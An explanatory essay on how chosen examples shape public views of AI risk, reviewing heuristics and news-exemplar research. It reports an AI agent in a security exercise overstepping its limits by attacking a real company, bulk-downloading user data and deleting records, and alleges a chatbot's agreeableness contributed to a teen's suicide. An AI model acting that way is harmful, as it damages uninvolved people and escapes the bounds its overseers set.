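# How the choice of illustrative examples shapes public understanding of AI risk

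## Examples in messages about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm, ranging from a biased hiring decision to the end of humanity. Most of the public encounters the subject through particular cases, such as a film, a lawsuit, a thought experiment, or a news story about a program that did something alarming. An illustrative example is a case, real or imagined, that someone uses to show what a general claim about risk means. The same claim can leave very different impressions depending on the example chosen.

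Three examples are widely used to illustrate the claim that a capable AI pursuing a goal its makers did not intend could do great harm.

One example is the paperclip machine imagined in Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake while designing the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Its top goal turns out to be making paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

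Another example is the chatbot user who came to harm. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his own life. The suit was the first to accuse the company of wrongful death, according to the BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Suits against the company over many kinds of alleged wrongdoing have since multiplied. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) covers thirteen new complaints from one week of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general.

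The newest example is the AI agent that entered a real system. An AI agent is a program that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company during a cybersecurity exercise. The testers had told the model to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, but a configuration mistake had left the exercise connected to the internet. The model found a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

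Someone who knows only the paperclip story would probably think of the danger as remote, total and rather strange, involving a very powerful future machine that is indifferent to people and a mistake nobody can undo. Someone who knows only the Raine case would think of a product teenagers already use, a company's duty of care, and courts and age limits as the remedy. Someone who knows only the agent story might conclude that AI risk is a branch of computer security, and that engineers could deal with it by checking their network settings. These are guesses based on the content of the stories, not measurements, but the three readers seem unlikely to form the same idea of AI risk.

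The cases also differ in how well they fit the claim. Bostrom invented the paperclip machine to fit it. The Raine case needs an extra premise, that training a chatbot to please its users can make it agree with them even when agreement is dangerous. A reader who never hears that premise will see a faulty product rather than an unintended goal. In the agent case, the model pursued the goal its testers had set but went too far to reach it, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

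### What "AI risk" covers

The term "AI risk" covers many kinds of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable output, loss of human control) and systemic risks (effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and choose for themselves). Even this list is selective, since the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy and copyright, which the newer one leaves out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of the technology.

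Public debate mostly uses a different distinction, between present harms and existential risk. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), lost jobs, and harm to vulnerable users. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Many dangers fit neither category, such as an attack with an AI-designed pathogen that kills thousands and then ends. Some cases can fit both. The agent that deleted a company's records caused present harm, and some people also saw it as an early sign of something worse.

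The *International AI Safety Report* is cautious about that second reading. It reserves "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. It treats present misbehaviour as a separate matter that may or may not foreshadow such scenarios. Loss of control, in the report's account, requires three conditions together: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Examples rarely show all three. The paperclip story assumes the ability, explains the source of the harmful tendency, and includes almost nothing about how anyone came to put the machine in a position to act. The agent story is largely about opportunity, since an open internet connection made the events possible.

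### Why the example often stands in for the evidence

Most warnings about everyday danger rely on a base rate, which is how often something happens among all the cases in which it could have. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of crashing from past crashes among similar drivers. A newspaper can open an article on road safety with one terrible accident, and a sceptical reader can still look up how common such accidents are.

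In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters have no reference class for extinction caused by AI, meaning no set of comparable past events from which to estimate its probability. For a driver, forecasters can use the records of similar drivers. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from their size and frequency to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no physical theory that would allow a similar extrapolation for AI extinction.

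People have tried to borrow a reference class anyway, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution. Freitas Groff (2023) examined a number of these and found that starting estimates for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a more than thousandfold difference that comes from how the comparisons are chosen and combined. Direct forecasts vary less, but still a great deal. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such numbers should not guide policy. Defenders of forecasting answer that a rough probability still lets people say what they expect with some precision, even about events with no clear precedent.

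The paperclip machine story is backed by an argument but no record of past cases, so readers of popular articles can easily mistake the story for evidence. The same goes for comparisons. In 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes it in full. The statement does not explain how AI might kill anyone, so readers who want to picture the danger have to draw on the other two.

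Present harms are better documented, but the evidence still has gaps. The *International AI Safety Report* describes robust evidence for some of them, such as harms from AI-generated media, but notes little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are. A court filing can establish a good deal about one teenager, but not how many other users were at similar risk or how many the chatbot helped.

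### Four things an example can change

People who disagree about whether an example "works" are often talking about different effects. There are four worth keeping apart.

Perceived probability is how likely a person judges an event to be, and perceived importance is how high they rank an issue among others that need attention. Someone can think an AI catastrophe quite likely and still care more about rent. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want to mobilise the public on AI, cite polls in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But respondents to their own five-country survey ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

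People understand the mechanism of a harm if they can explain how it would come about and recognise the same process in a new case. Teachers usually want examples to have this effect, but surveys seldom measure it. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars, who thought that the dominant stories about AI mislead the public. The negative stories they picked out included machines surpassing and overpowering humanity, and AI threatening a person's own livelihood and safety. These interviews provide informed opinion, but they did not test anyone's understanding.

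Messages can also engage readers, leading them to read on, share the text, sign a petition or write to a representative. An engaging text does not necessarily persuade. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants read short pieces on AI safety and generally liked them, but their answers about risk shifted only slightly towards concern, too little to show that the reading had an effect.

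"Concern", the word most polls use, does not match any of the four. A person may report more concern because the event now seems more likely, because it seems worse, or because the story was upsetting. So when an article reports that an example "raised concern by ten points", it helps to know what the question was. One of the four can also rise while another falls. The paperclip machine might teach a reader very well how a harmless-looking goal leads to disaster, but make the disaster sound too silly to be likely. The Raine case might move many people to sign a petition without giving them any idea why anyone worries about extinction.

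### How a message test works

A message test is an experiment or survey that compares how people respond to different wordings, themes or examples. The study by Hoes and Gilardi is a good model of the experimental kind. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three of the groups read five news headlines each, with their opening lines. One group's headlines were about AI as a catastrophic threat, another's were about its immediate dangers, and the third's were about its benefits. A control group read none. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so a later difference in their answers probably comes from the headlines.

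Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Because each reading group saw five headlines, the experiment can show the effect of a theme but not of any single headline. The control group read nothing, so a difference between it and the extinction group could partly come from reading about AI at all, which is a reason to compare the extinction group with the other reading groups too.

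In the first experiment, the researchers asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In the third experiment, participants rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones, but about equally significant if they occurred.

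Researchers usually report the size of a difference as an effect size, $d$:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of the group that saw the message} - \text{average of the control group}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate a danger from 1 to 10, the control group averages 5.0, the group that read an example averages 5.5, and the standard deviation is 2.5. Then $d$, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Bigsby and Bigman (2019) pooled 26 comparisons with 5,480 participants, covering messages on many subjects, and found that messages containing examples of individual cases persuaded more than messages with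 base rates or no examples, with an average effect of 0.26. If answers follow the usual bell curve, about 60 per cent of the people who saw an example would score above the average person who did not, compared with 50 per cent if examples had no effect. Most of the variation between people therefore has other causes.

Small effects are easy to confuse with chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four should pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if headlines had no effect. They therefore also report figures corrected for the number of tests. In their second experiment, the extinction headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely but less significant. After correction, neither result quite met the threshold, and neither appeared again in the larger third experiment.

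Some message tests have no control group and instead question the same people before and after the message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience this way at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026, with separate questions on perceived risk, confidence in that judgement and how high a priority the problem should have. This design can detect individual people changing their minds. But the audience had chosen to come, and a change might reflect the occasion, or a wish to be consistent or polite, as much as the arguments. To avoid repeating questions, the experiment *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked participants different questions on the same topic before and after reading, and compared each person's overall scores.

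Trippenbach and colleagues used a forced choice instead. They showed each of 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. This method ranks messages well against one another, but it cannot show that the top message changed anyone's mind. Even a weak message can rank first among weaker ones, and people may not act on a message they find compelling.

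None of these studies measured understanding. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including petition signatures and feelings about AI, but none required participants to explain how a system might escape human control. A test of understanding would have to do something like ask people to describe the mechanism in their own words or see whether they can correctly predict what happens in a new case.

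The agent story shows why concern is a poor substitute for understanding. A reader might come away much more worried, believing that the model had formed its own plan and was trying to escape. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. A concern scale would count this reader as a success for the message, even though the reader had misunderstood the mechanism. Another reader might understand exactly what happened, see how much depended on a faulty test set-up, and end up less worried than before.

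Researchers can tell when an example makes people overestimate deaths from shark attacks, because they can compare the estimates with records. No such records exist for extinction caused by AI, so a message test can measure how much an example raises or lowers people's estimates of its probability, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

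## Ease of recall and judged probability

An example can raise someone's estimate of a danger without telling them how common the danger is. The best-known explanation comes from *Availability* (1973), by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort and usually works.

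Suppose a survey asks how often AI chatbots give dangerous advice. Hardly anyone knows the figure, so a respondent searches memory for cases, such as a news story, a friend's complaint, or an answer that looked wrong. If nothing turns up, the respondent may try to imagine a case. The respondent then judges how common such cases are by how easily they came to mind, and answers "often" if they came quickly.

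Tversky and Kahneman thought people could sense how easily examples would come to mind without searching their memory for them. To test this, they gave 28 people a few seconds to guess how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the guesses correlated at 0.93 with the number people actually named.

Someone who has just read about an AI agent deleting a company's records will probably think of it at once when asked whether AI agents are dangerous. How quickly the story comes to mind depends on how recently they read it and how striking it was, and very little on how many agents have done such things.

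### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman showed that ease of recall can mislead by asking questions with known answers. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words of at least three letters. All five appear more often as the third letter. But it is much easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place, such as "ask", and 105 of the 152 chose the first position for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter came first twice as often as third. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

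The error itself has been replicated. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) reran ten psychological findings, including the letter task, with 2,696 students at 20 North American institutions and 737 people online. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replication attempts, lists the letter task as a success with an effect size of $d$ = 0.50. Because the task has no control group, $d$ measures how far the average answer lay from a neutral one. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of people leaned the wrong way, the same share as in the original study (105 out of 152).

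The cause of the error is less certain. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, took up an objection from the psychologists Lopes and Oden that the five letters are unusual, because 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in the first position than in the third. Someone who roughly knew this but knew nothing about K in particular would sensibly guess "first" and be wrong on all five.

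Sedlmeier and colleagues then asked German speakers how often a wider set of letters, including vowels, appeared in first and second place. In a separate task, students had ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in one of those positions. For every letter, students produced at least as many words with it in first place. If people judged frequency by ease of recall, they should have rated every letter as more common in first place. Their judgements instead mostly followed the real frequencies, though they tended to overestimate low ones and underestimate high ones. Repeating the original task cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict the same mistake.

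The experiment with famous names is a closer parallel to AI stories. Participants listened to a list of 39 names. In some versions, 19 of the names belonged to very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 to less famous men. In others, the famous names were the men's. Of 99 people asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other participants wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others, so a famous name was about one and a half times as likely to be recalled. The famous names made up 49 per cent of the list but 59 per cent of the names people recalled.

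### From remembered cases to an estimate

The same arithmetic applies to AI, probably with a larger gap in memorability. Imagine 1,000 uses of an AI system, of which 20 go wrong. Nobody remembers all 1,000. Suppose people are 25 times as likely to remember a harmful case as an uneventful one (the 25 is invented for illustration). The 20 harmful uses then count for 20 × 25 = 500 in memory, against 980 for the uneventful ones, and harm makes up this share of what comes to mind:

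$$\frac{20 \times 25}{20 \times 25 + 980} = \frac{500}{1480} \approx 34\%$$

The true share is 2 per cent. Someone who treated their memories as a fair sample would overestimate the danger about seventeenfold, even though everything they remembered had happened.

More generally, if $p$ is the true share of harmful cases and $w$ is how many times more memorable they are, the remembered share is $pw/(pw + 1 - p)$. For very rare harms, this is close to $w$ times the true share. With $w = 25$, if only 2 uses in 10,000 went wrong, the remembered share would be about 0.5 per cent, which is 25 times the true share but still small. The exaggeration is proportionally smaller for common harms. If half of all uses went wrong, the remembered share would be 96 per cent, slightly less than double the true share.

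People can also underestimate a risk, because they cannot remember harm they never noticed. If 200 of 1,000 chatbot answers contain a mistake and the user notices one in ten of those mistakes, the user will remember 20, which suggests an error rate of 2 per cent when the real rate is 20 per cent. A job applicant rejected by a biased screening program may never learn that a program was involved, and so would have no example to recall.

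Few people would estimate a probability directly from what they remember. Anyone who knows that disasters make better stories than ordinary days will lower their estimate to compensate, but they do not know the value of $w$, so they cannot tell how much to lower it.

### When ease is a good guide

People rely on ease of recall because it usually works. Common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, people heard pairs of personality traits up to four times each and then judged how often each pair had occurred. Their answers were generally accurate, with a slight bias towards pairs that seem to belong together, such as "selfish" and "greedy".

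Ease of recall works when a person has met a fair sample of the cases and remembers the dull ones about as well as the striking ones. A programmer who uses a coding assistant all day is well placed to judge how often its code fails to run, since failures of that kind are hard to miss and successes are part of the same working day. The same programmer is badly placed to judge how often chatbots harm teenagers. Those cases arrive through the news, and nobody reports a conversation that ended normally. (People's estimates of causes of death are the usual evidence that news coverage distorts judgement, though the evidence is more mixed than its fame suggests.)

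People can also judge a probability from the wrong group of cases. Tversky and Kahneman describe a clinician who wonders whether a patient is likely to attempt suicide. The clinician most easily remembers the patients who made attempts, nearly all of whom were severely depressed, and may conclude that any severely depressed patient is likely to make one. But the clinician needs to know what share of depressed patients attempt suicide, and only a minority do. Readers of the Raine case could make the same mistake if they recall other users who came to harm after confiding in a chatbot and conclude that confiding in a chatbot usually ends badly.

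### Events that have never happened

People cannot judge the probability of human extinction by recalling past cases, because there are none. At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems so unique that the past is no guide, people try to construct a scenario that leads from the present to the event. The event seems impossible or very unlikely if they can think of no reasonable scenario, and probable if they can think of many or if one is especially compelling.

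Tversky and Kahneman used accidental nuclear war as their example. They wrote that many readers must have noticed that such a war seemed more likely after they had watched a vivid film about it, but they ran no experiment to test this. All their experiments had answers that could be counted, and they presented their discussion of unique events partly as speculation. The original paper therefore has the least evidence for the part of the theory closest to AI catastrophe.

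If the speculation is right, the ease of imagining a danger can push estimates of its probability up or down. Tversky and Kahneman quote a study of people who managed land on flood plains, who seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about and had trouble imagining a flood unlike any they had seen. Someone who cannot picture how a computer program could kill anybody may likewise mistake that difficulty for impossibility. Someone who knows the paperclip story may think the danger more likely only because they have a scenario in mind. Tversky and Kahneman hoped that studying heuristics would show whether a given judgement was probably too high or too low. That hope seems optimistic for AI catastrophe, because the theory predicts underestimates from people with no scenario and overestimates from people with a good one, and we cannot use it to tell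 which group is nearer the truth.

Tversky and Kahneman also expected the scenarios people construct to be too simple, with one or two obvious things changing and everything else staying the same. In a conflict, people often imagine that the opponent will stay the same. A mediocre chess player discovers new possibilities on switching sides, because it becomes obvious that the opponent can make plans too. Tversky and Kahneman called this tendency to credit the other side with less initiative than oneself the "fallacy of initiative".

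The idea fits some familiar arguments about AI. A person who says that we could always unplug a dangerous machine has assumed that the machine will do nothing to stop us. The paperclip story makes a similar assumption about humanity, since nobody in it does anything about the factories. Either assumption may be correct, but people seldom notice that they have made one. Tversky and Kahneman add that settling on one scenario makes others harder to think of, especially those with a different ending. Detail can also mislead, since an extra step can make a story more convincing even though it can only make the whole sequence less probable.

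### When listing more examples lowers the estimate

People in the famous-names experiment may have gone by how easily the famous names came to mind, or by the names they remembered, most of which were famous. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) pointed out in *Ease of Retrieval as Information* that both processes lead to the same answer. The difference matters for anyone choosing examples. If people go by the cases they remember, bringing ten dangers to mind should worry them more than bringing two. If they go by how easily the cases come to mind, ten could worry them less, because ten are harder to recall.

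Schwarz and colleagues designed a task in which ease of recall would conflict with the number of examples recalled. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Earlier trials had shown that most people could easily think of eight or nine such occasions but struggled to think of more than ten. On a scale from 1 to 10, the women who described six occasions rated themselves 6.3 on average, and those who described twelve rated themselves 5.2. The second group recalled twice as many examples but felt less assertive, apparently because they reasoned that a truly assertive person would not find the task so hard. Women who described unassertive behaviour showed the opposite pattern, rating themselves 5.2 after six occasions and 6.2 after twelve.

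The pattern in this first experiment fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant in a second, with 158 students. In a third, 78 women did the task while listening to meditation music, which the researchers told them would bring back either assertive or unassertive memories. Some of the women could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty of recall to the music. Among them the pattern reversed, and those who had listed twelve assertive occasions rated themselves as more assertive than those who had listed six. People seem to use the feeling of difficulty only when they have no other explanation for it.

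*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which Rothman and Schwarz used the same method to study perceived risk of heart disease. Participants recalled either three or eight things they did that raised their risk. Those with no family history of the disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight than after recalling three. When asked to recall behaviour that lowered their risk, they felt more vulnerable after eight. An exercise meant to make people take a risk seriously could therefore have the opposite effect if it required too many examples.

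### How the ease findings have held up

For a long time the ease-of-retrieval effect looked like one of the more secure results in social psychology. The meta-analysis *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2018) statistically pooled 582 effect sizes from 142 papers. The average effect was equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.5 in studies that followed the original design and asked for a judgement directly related to the listed examples. Correcting for journals' preference for experiments that worked reduced the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.4.

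Other parts of their analysis fit the theory less well. People's own reports of how easy the task felt accounted for between a third and a half of the effect, so something else must also contribute. Perhaps people who strain to list many examples start to think of counterexamples. Widening the gap between the small and large numbers of examples also made little difference, which is odd if difficulty is the cause.

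Large direct tests of the original experiment later failed to reproduce its result. Yeager, Krosnick and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven well-known findings on representative samples of American adults. Six replicated, though the effects were weaker than in earlier studies of students. The ease-of-retrieval effect did not replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) found no sign that ease of recall influences eyewitnesses' confidence, and then failed to replicate the assertiveness result with 661 participants. In three of their four studies, people found it harder to list more examples but did not change their judgements because of it.

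Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?*, a critical reanalysis on a blog about research methods, concludes that there may be no effect. When larger studies count for more in Weingarten and Hutchinson's data, the corrected average is practically zero. In a new collection of 128 published tests, 83 per cent were significant, but the spread of the results suggests that only about 8 per cent of all the tests researchers ran would have been. Methods of correcting for unpublished failures have known weaknesses, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it agrees with the two largest direct tests. The few stronger results in the collection concern things participants knew little about, such as how expensive a shop is. AI risk may be such a topic for many members of the public, whereas most people already have a settled view of how assertive they are.

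The feeling of ease, then, probably has little if any influence on most judgements. The calculation about 1,000 uses of AI requires only that people remember some cases better than others and base their estimates on what they remember. The famous-names experiment is evidence for this weaker claim however people reached their answers.

### Thinking of two ways AI could go wrong, or ten

Suppose a teacher asks half a class to write down two ways AI could go wrong and the other half to write down ten, then asks everyone how likely a serious AI disaster is. If students judge by what they listed, the second group will be more worried because its list is longer. If they judge by how easy the task felt, the second group will be less worried, because most of its members will run out of ideas at five or six and decide that there cannot be many dangers, while the first group will find the task easy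 and conclude that there are plenty. Judging by ease also predicts that people who struggle to list ten reasons why AI will turn out well will end up more worried than people who list two.

Given how the replications turned out, the most likely result is a small difference or none. It would also depend on who was in the class. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the effect shrank among people with strong opinions or expertise, and among those whom experimenters had led to think carefully, so AI researchers would probably judge by what was on their list. Beginners who cannot list more than four examples may decide that they know too little about computers, and the experiment with the music suggests that this explanation would stop them from drawing any conclusion about AI.

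Readers of an article that lists ten dangers do not have to recall any themselves, unlike people asked to think of ten. Weingarten and Hutchinson excluded conditions in which people only read what others had written. The heart disease experiment therefore does not support keeping lists short, although there may be other reasons to do so.

Running the experiment on AI risk would take about 400 people in each group to have a reasonable chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. Schwarz and colleagues had about ten per group in their first experiment. It would also be worth recording what people wrote, because examples of different kinds may have different effects even when their number is the same. Writing down two stories of runaway machines may make extinction easier to imagine, while writing down two lawsuits over chatbots may not.

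## News coverage, perceived danger and perceived importance

People get most of their examples of AI going wrong from the news, and editors pick stories partly because they are unusual. If people judge danger by the cases they remember, their estimates should be wrong in the same direction as the coverage. The evidence for this comes largely from one study of causes of death, though textbooks often present it as settled.

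### Forty-one causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, listed 41 causes of death in the United States, ranging from causes that killed almost nobody to heart disease, which killed about 738,000 people a year. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, looked at pairs of causes and said which was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American. Strokes killed 85 per cent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students and 23 per cent of the League members chose stroke. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about 20 times as many.

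In another experiment, 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. For scale, the researchers told some that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and told the others that electrocution killed 1,000. Both groups overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The group given the car accident figure estimated that botulism killed 379 people (the true figure was 2) and heart disease 25,900. Drama cannot explain this error, because the same people also greatly overestimated deaths from measles and whooping cough.

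Even after the researchers allowed for that general tendency, people gave relatively high estimates for floods, tornadoes, cancer and accidents, and relatively low ones for asthma, diabetes, tuberculosis and heart disease. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. Lightning did not fit the pattern, since it is a dramatic way to die but was among the underestimated causes.

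To see whether the news might be responsible, Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide was 23 per cent less common than suicide, but the newspaper reported it almost ten times as often. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper was the best single predictor of which causes people would overestimate, better than any other measure the researchers tried, including how many victims people knew personally.

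The researchers also tried to correct the errors. They warned 30 students that publicity and memorable details can mislead, and asked them to guard against both. On 31 pairs of causes, these students did no better overall than students who received no warning. A second attempt, with worked examples, also failed. A journalist who adds "such cases are rare" to a story about a chatbot may therefore change readers' impressions less than they hope, though a general warning about bias differs from a specific figure.

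### Do people believe what the news over-reports?

Lichtenstein and colleagues saw the difference between dramatic and quiet causes by inspecting their results, without testing it statistically. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested it statistically and looked for studies that had repeated the work. Only two had measured both people's estimates and media coverage, one in Germany with 45 participants and one in Switzerland with 85.

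Pachur compared the order of the causes, because the raw numbers were too lopsided for ordinary statistics. If a cause has rank $r$ among $N$ causes, counting up from the rarest, its relative rank is

$$\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

which runs from 0 for the rarest to 1 for the most common. Each cause has one relative rank for actual deaths, another for media coverage and a third for people's estimates. Tornadoes were tenth from the bottom in actual deaths, a relative rank of 9/40, or 0.23. In the Eugene newspaper they were eighth from the top, which is 0.83. In the estimates of the group told about car accidents they were fourteenth from the bottom, which is 0.33. The newspaper had moved tornadoes up by 0.6, while the readers had moved them up by only 0.1.

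Pachur sorted the causes into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, leaving out two that were hard to classify. Across the three studies, the media ranked dramatic causes about ten places too high relative to undramatic ones in a list of 41 (a gap of about 0.26). In people's estimates the gap was little more than one place (0.03). The Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival, was above 2,400 for media distortion. For people's estimates, the data fit "no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes" about seven times better than the alternative. The 1978 results did show people overestimating dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones, but neither replication did.

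The case against the textbook claim is weaker than these figures suggest. When Pachur added eight datasets that had recorded estimates but not media coverage, the gap grew to about two places and the Bayes factor became inconclusive. Ranks also hide some errors, since murder's rank might barely change even if everyone thought it was five times as common as it is. A small distortion is still possible, but the data give little support to the idea that people simply absorb the proportions of the news.

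Pachur's explanation is that people notice where their examples come from. All three studies asked participants about cases among people they knew, and these predicted the estimates well, with a Bayes factor of about 120. Media coverage predicted them only in the 1978 data. People may easily recall a murder from the news and still disregard it, because they know that newspapers do not report a fair sample of deaths. Relying on acquaintances is also fairly sensible, since in all three studies these personal cases matched the official statistics somewhat better than the news did.

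### When nobody knows a victim

Few people know anyone whom a chatbot has encouraged to take their own life, and human extinction has not happened. Pachur's proposal does not cover what people do when they know of no cases in their own social circle.

People might rely on the news to judge AI harm because they have nothing else to go on. In that case, coverage would influence their estimates of AI harm more than their estimates of deaths from heart disease. Or they might reason that if chatbots often harmed people, they would have heard of a victim by now. That inference works reasonably well for harms that victims notice and talk about, but badly for hidden ones.

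The findings on causes of death are a limited precedent for AI risk. Hardly any of the students in Oregon knew someone who had died of botulism or in a tornado. They overestimated deaths from both, but they also overestimated deaths from vitamin poisoning, which the newspaper never mentioned. So people may exaggerate a rare AI harm because it is rare, regardless of news coverage. The students had also lived all their lives in a country that has tornadoes, which gave them some background knowledge.

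Besides news stories, ordinary users have their own conversations with chatbots to judge by. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes every week for two years can weigh the story of Adam Raine against many uneventful conversations, but has no similar experience to weigh against a warning about superintelligence, because no superintelligent system has been in use.

### A few cases and the true figure

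Communication researchers, including Dolf Zillmann and Hans-Bernd Brosius, have edited news reports to study how the individual cases in them influence readers' judgements. They call the cases exemplars and their influence exemplification.

*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996) tested several versions of an article about American family farmers, a minority of whom were in financial trouble. Some versions described only failing farms, some described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and others used a mixture. The general information about the problem was precise in some versions and vague in others. Readers who saw only failing farms gave the least accurate estimates of how many farms were failing, even though the article also contained information that should have corrected them. Readers of the proportional version were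 the most accurate. The differences remained among people who answered one or two weeks later.

A reporter writing about farms could choose examples in proportion, because a sizeable minority of farms were failing and a handful of cases can reflect that. A reporter could not do this for most AI harms. If a hiring program wrongly rejected one applicant in 500, an article describing one wronged applicant would have to describe 499 others to keep the proportions right. Almost any article about a rare harm therefore resembles the version with only failing farms.

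The mix of cases may matter more than the number. *The narrative bias revisited* reports experiments in which people read sets of single-case stories and judged how likely an event was. Adding more stories in which the event happened had no effect as long as their share of the total stayed the same. Readers seem to treat the stories as a sample from which to estimate the likelihood. By this logic, if no stories covered other users, five stories about chatbots that harmed their users would mislead people about as badly as ten. The bias also depended partly on whether the researchers asked about probability or about how risky something seemed.

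Individual cases do not always influence people more than figures do. *The effect of popular exemplars and expert account base-rate information* tested an invented television news item on about 1,000 people. In some versions, members of the public gave their opinions, and in others, an expert reported what the public thought overall. Both changed viewers' impressions of public opinion, but the expert had the larger effect, perhaps because a credible person was speaking the numbers aloud. Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues (2014), in *Exemplars Can Affect Readers' Judgment About News Story*, found that a photograph could mislead readers of an article about hunger in Florida, and that a pie chart partly corrected the error. In both studies, good presentation seems to have made the figures more effective.

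The size of the effect depends on the outcome measured. *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?* (Scherr, Müller and Fast, 2013) reviews evidence that exemplars change people's impressions of what others think more than they change people's own opinions or intentions. It cites earlier experiments with medium to large effects, between 0.49 and 1.09 on the $d$ scale. Pooled results from many experiments also indicate that exemplars mostly influence beliefs about the state of the world, such as how common something is, but the effect looks less secure once researchers account for several measurements often coming from the same people. Bigsby and Bigman found a much smaller average effect on persuasion.

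These results seem to conflict with Pachur's, but participants in the death studies drew on a lifetime of knowledge about familiar causes, whereas many readers of the farm article had only the information they had just read. AI harms are probably closer to the farm case, because they are new and most people know little about how common they are. This suggests that a well-chosen case could mislead readers about how common an AI harm is, at least for a few weeks. It is unclear how long the error lasts when readers also have other news and their own experience to draw on.

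### From danger to importance

People may doubt that a danger is common and still come to see it as important. Pachur says that the findings on death estimates do not contradict the evidence that news affects public concern and political priorities.

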